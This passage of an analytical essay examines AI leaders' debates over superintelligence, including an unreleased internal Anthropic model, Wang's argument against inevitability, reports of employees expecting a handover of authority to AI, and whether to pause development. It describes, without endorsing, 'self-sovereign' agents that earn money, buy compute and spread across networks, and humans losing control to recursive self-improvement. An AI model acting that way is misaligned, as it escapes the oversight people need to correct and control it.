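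Anthropic had described something close to this in August. Its risk report mentioned a "Model 2" that the company had no plans to release but that staff used "heavily" for coding, running agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains as a normal part of research, and did not say it was too dangerous to sell. But a policy that covers only releases would never apply to such a model, however capable it was.

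### Wang's case against inevitability

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, published an essay on X on 22 November, after an Anthropic mathematician and Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He criticised a "particular form of lazy thinking within the AI industry", the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only remaining problem is making it safe. The next day he added that leaders of other companies had already said much of the same, but that "this path is not inevitable".

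Wang argues that if AI can prove the Riemann Hypothesis, which defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years, it no longer lacks intelligence. It lacks practical things such as specialist know-how, the right connections to other systems and the chance to run experiments. He thinks AI research demands much less intellect than that proof, so AI should soon be able to automate it. Progress in nearly every field could then become too fast for people to understand or monitor. Wang finds it hard to imagine people controlling unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or a system a thousand times smarter than they are. He concludes that the industry has to take "meaningfully different actions" and not only work harder on safety, according to the long extracts in TheWrap.

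The step from mathematics to AI research is the weakest. Mathematicians can check a finished proof line by line, whereas a researcher choosing between two training methods may have to spend weeks and millions of dollars to learn which is better. METR found in November that AI was greatly speeding up research at Anthropic but couldn't yet make the most important contributions alone. Wang mentions experiments as a remaining gap, but a gap that takes months to close strongly affects how soon people might lose control.

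Wang argues that his opponents have given up the choice of what kind of AI to build and how fast. They can do this without being fatalistic about preparation, since somebody who thinks superintelligence is inevitable may still work day and night to make it safe. Similarly, a town council might put great effort into making a new motorway safe without ever asking whether the town needed one.

Wang, who leads a laboratory named after superintelligence, also wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". This sounds like the view he rejects, but the two are consistent if he means that superintelligence is coming on the current path and that the industry could take another. He says little about that other path. The concrete measures he mentions are Meta's delay of Muse, an industry accord on superintelligence and Zuckerberg's request about computing power. None of them would stop Meta from building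 superintelligence.

### Handing decisions to AI

Even if alignment worked and people could trust a superintelligence, they would still have to decide how much to let it decide. On 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

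An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has argued for human control of AI in many public remarks and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. This answers the charge that handing over authority is company policy, but it doesn't show what employees believe. The claim of "a consensus among some employees" is too vague to check.

In February, Amodei told the New York Times that people would want to give AI the decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though society would need time to adapt. He has imagined AI systems leading research teams that include people, and an economy in which AI distributes resources by rules it might derive from human values. But he has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

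People who favour handing over authority to AI compare it to self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars crash less often than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less. Similarly, they argue, if AI can prevent disasters or cure patients better than any person, refusing its decisions would lead to more deaths.

The comparison works for decisions that resemble driving. A hospital can compare thousands of AI diagnoses with what later happened to the patients, and go back to human doctors if the results get worse. It doesn't work for going to war, because a country makes that decision too rarely to collect useful statistics. It also doesn't work for dividing up an economy's income, because people disagree about what a good result would be. A country also couldn't easily take back control from a system that already ran its army.

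Other executives objected on principle. Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, but that not everyone who expected one thought it would be good. An employee who predicts a handover may therefore be trying to prevent it.

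People could also lose authority without choosing to give it up. In September Ball described "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Amodei said democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. A general might consider human judgement better in every respect but speed and still hand over the decision to fire. Executives who promise to keep people in charge would have to stop such an arms race as well as resist the temptation to defer to a wise machine.

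### What they actually disagree about

Hubinger and Coxon agree that AI could kill everyone, and Hubinger said publicly that Coxon was right, but Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and Coxon left. They seem to disagree about whether Anthropic makes the race safer or faster. Their posts don't show that they value human survival differently. Anthropic's effect on the race depends largely on how its rivals respond. Hubinger's choice looks better than Coxon's if OpenAI adopts evaluators like Anthropic's, and worse if OpenAI copies only Anthropic's pace.

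Amodei gives three reasons for refusing to stop developing AI altogether: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely. Someone could reject any one of these and accept the other two.

The first is about what rivals will do, which negotiation can change. Bessent says China won't pause, while Lifland wants to find out by pausing and offering a deal. Inspections that could confirm a halt would help here, but they would matter much less to someone who objects to pausing because it would delay medical cures.

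The third reason is about facts. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Researchers could narrow this disagreement by testing whether their methods find faults that colleagues have deliberately hidden in a model, and whether those methods still work on the next model. Whether AI will soon automate AI research, as Wang claims, is also a question of fact, and outside measurements like METR's will probably settle it within a few years.

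The second reason depends partly on values, because a slowdown would delay the benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose 10 million people would die because of a year's delay in AI-assisted medicine, but giving developers that year to work on safety would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save 80 million lives on average. Lives saved would equal lives lost if the delay cut the risk by only an eighth of a percentage point. Many people would accept that calculation, but some would refuse to let identifiable patients die to reduce the risk of a disaster that may never happen, and better forecasts wouldn't change their minds.

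The argument over handing authority to AI is even more clearly about values. Altman and Wang want people to keep control of their future. Amodei agrees in many cases, even where AI would make better decisions, but he would give up control in some cases where lives are at stake. Researchers can measure how many lives an AI's decisions would save, but that doesn't settle how many of those lives people should be willing to lose to keep deciding for themselves.
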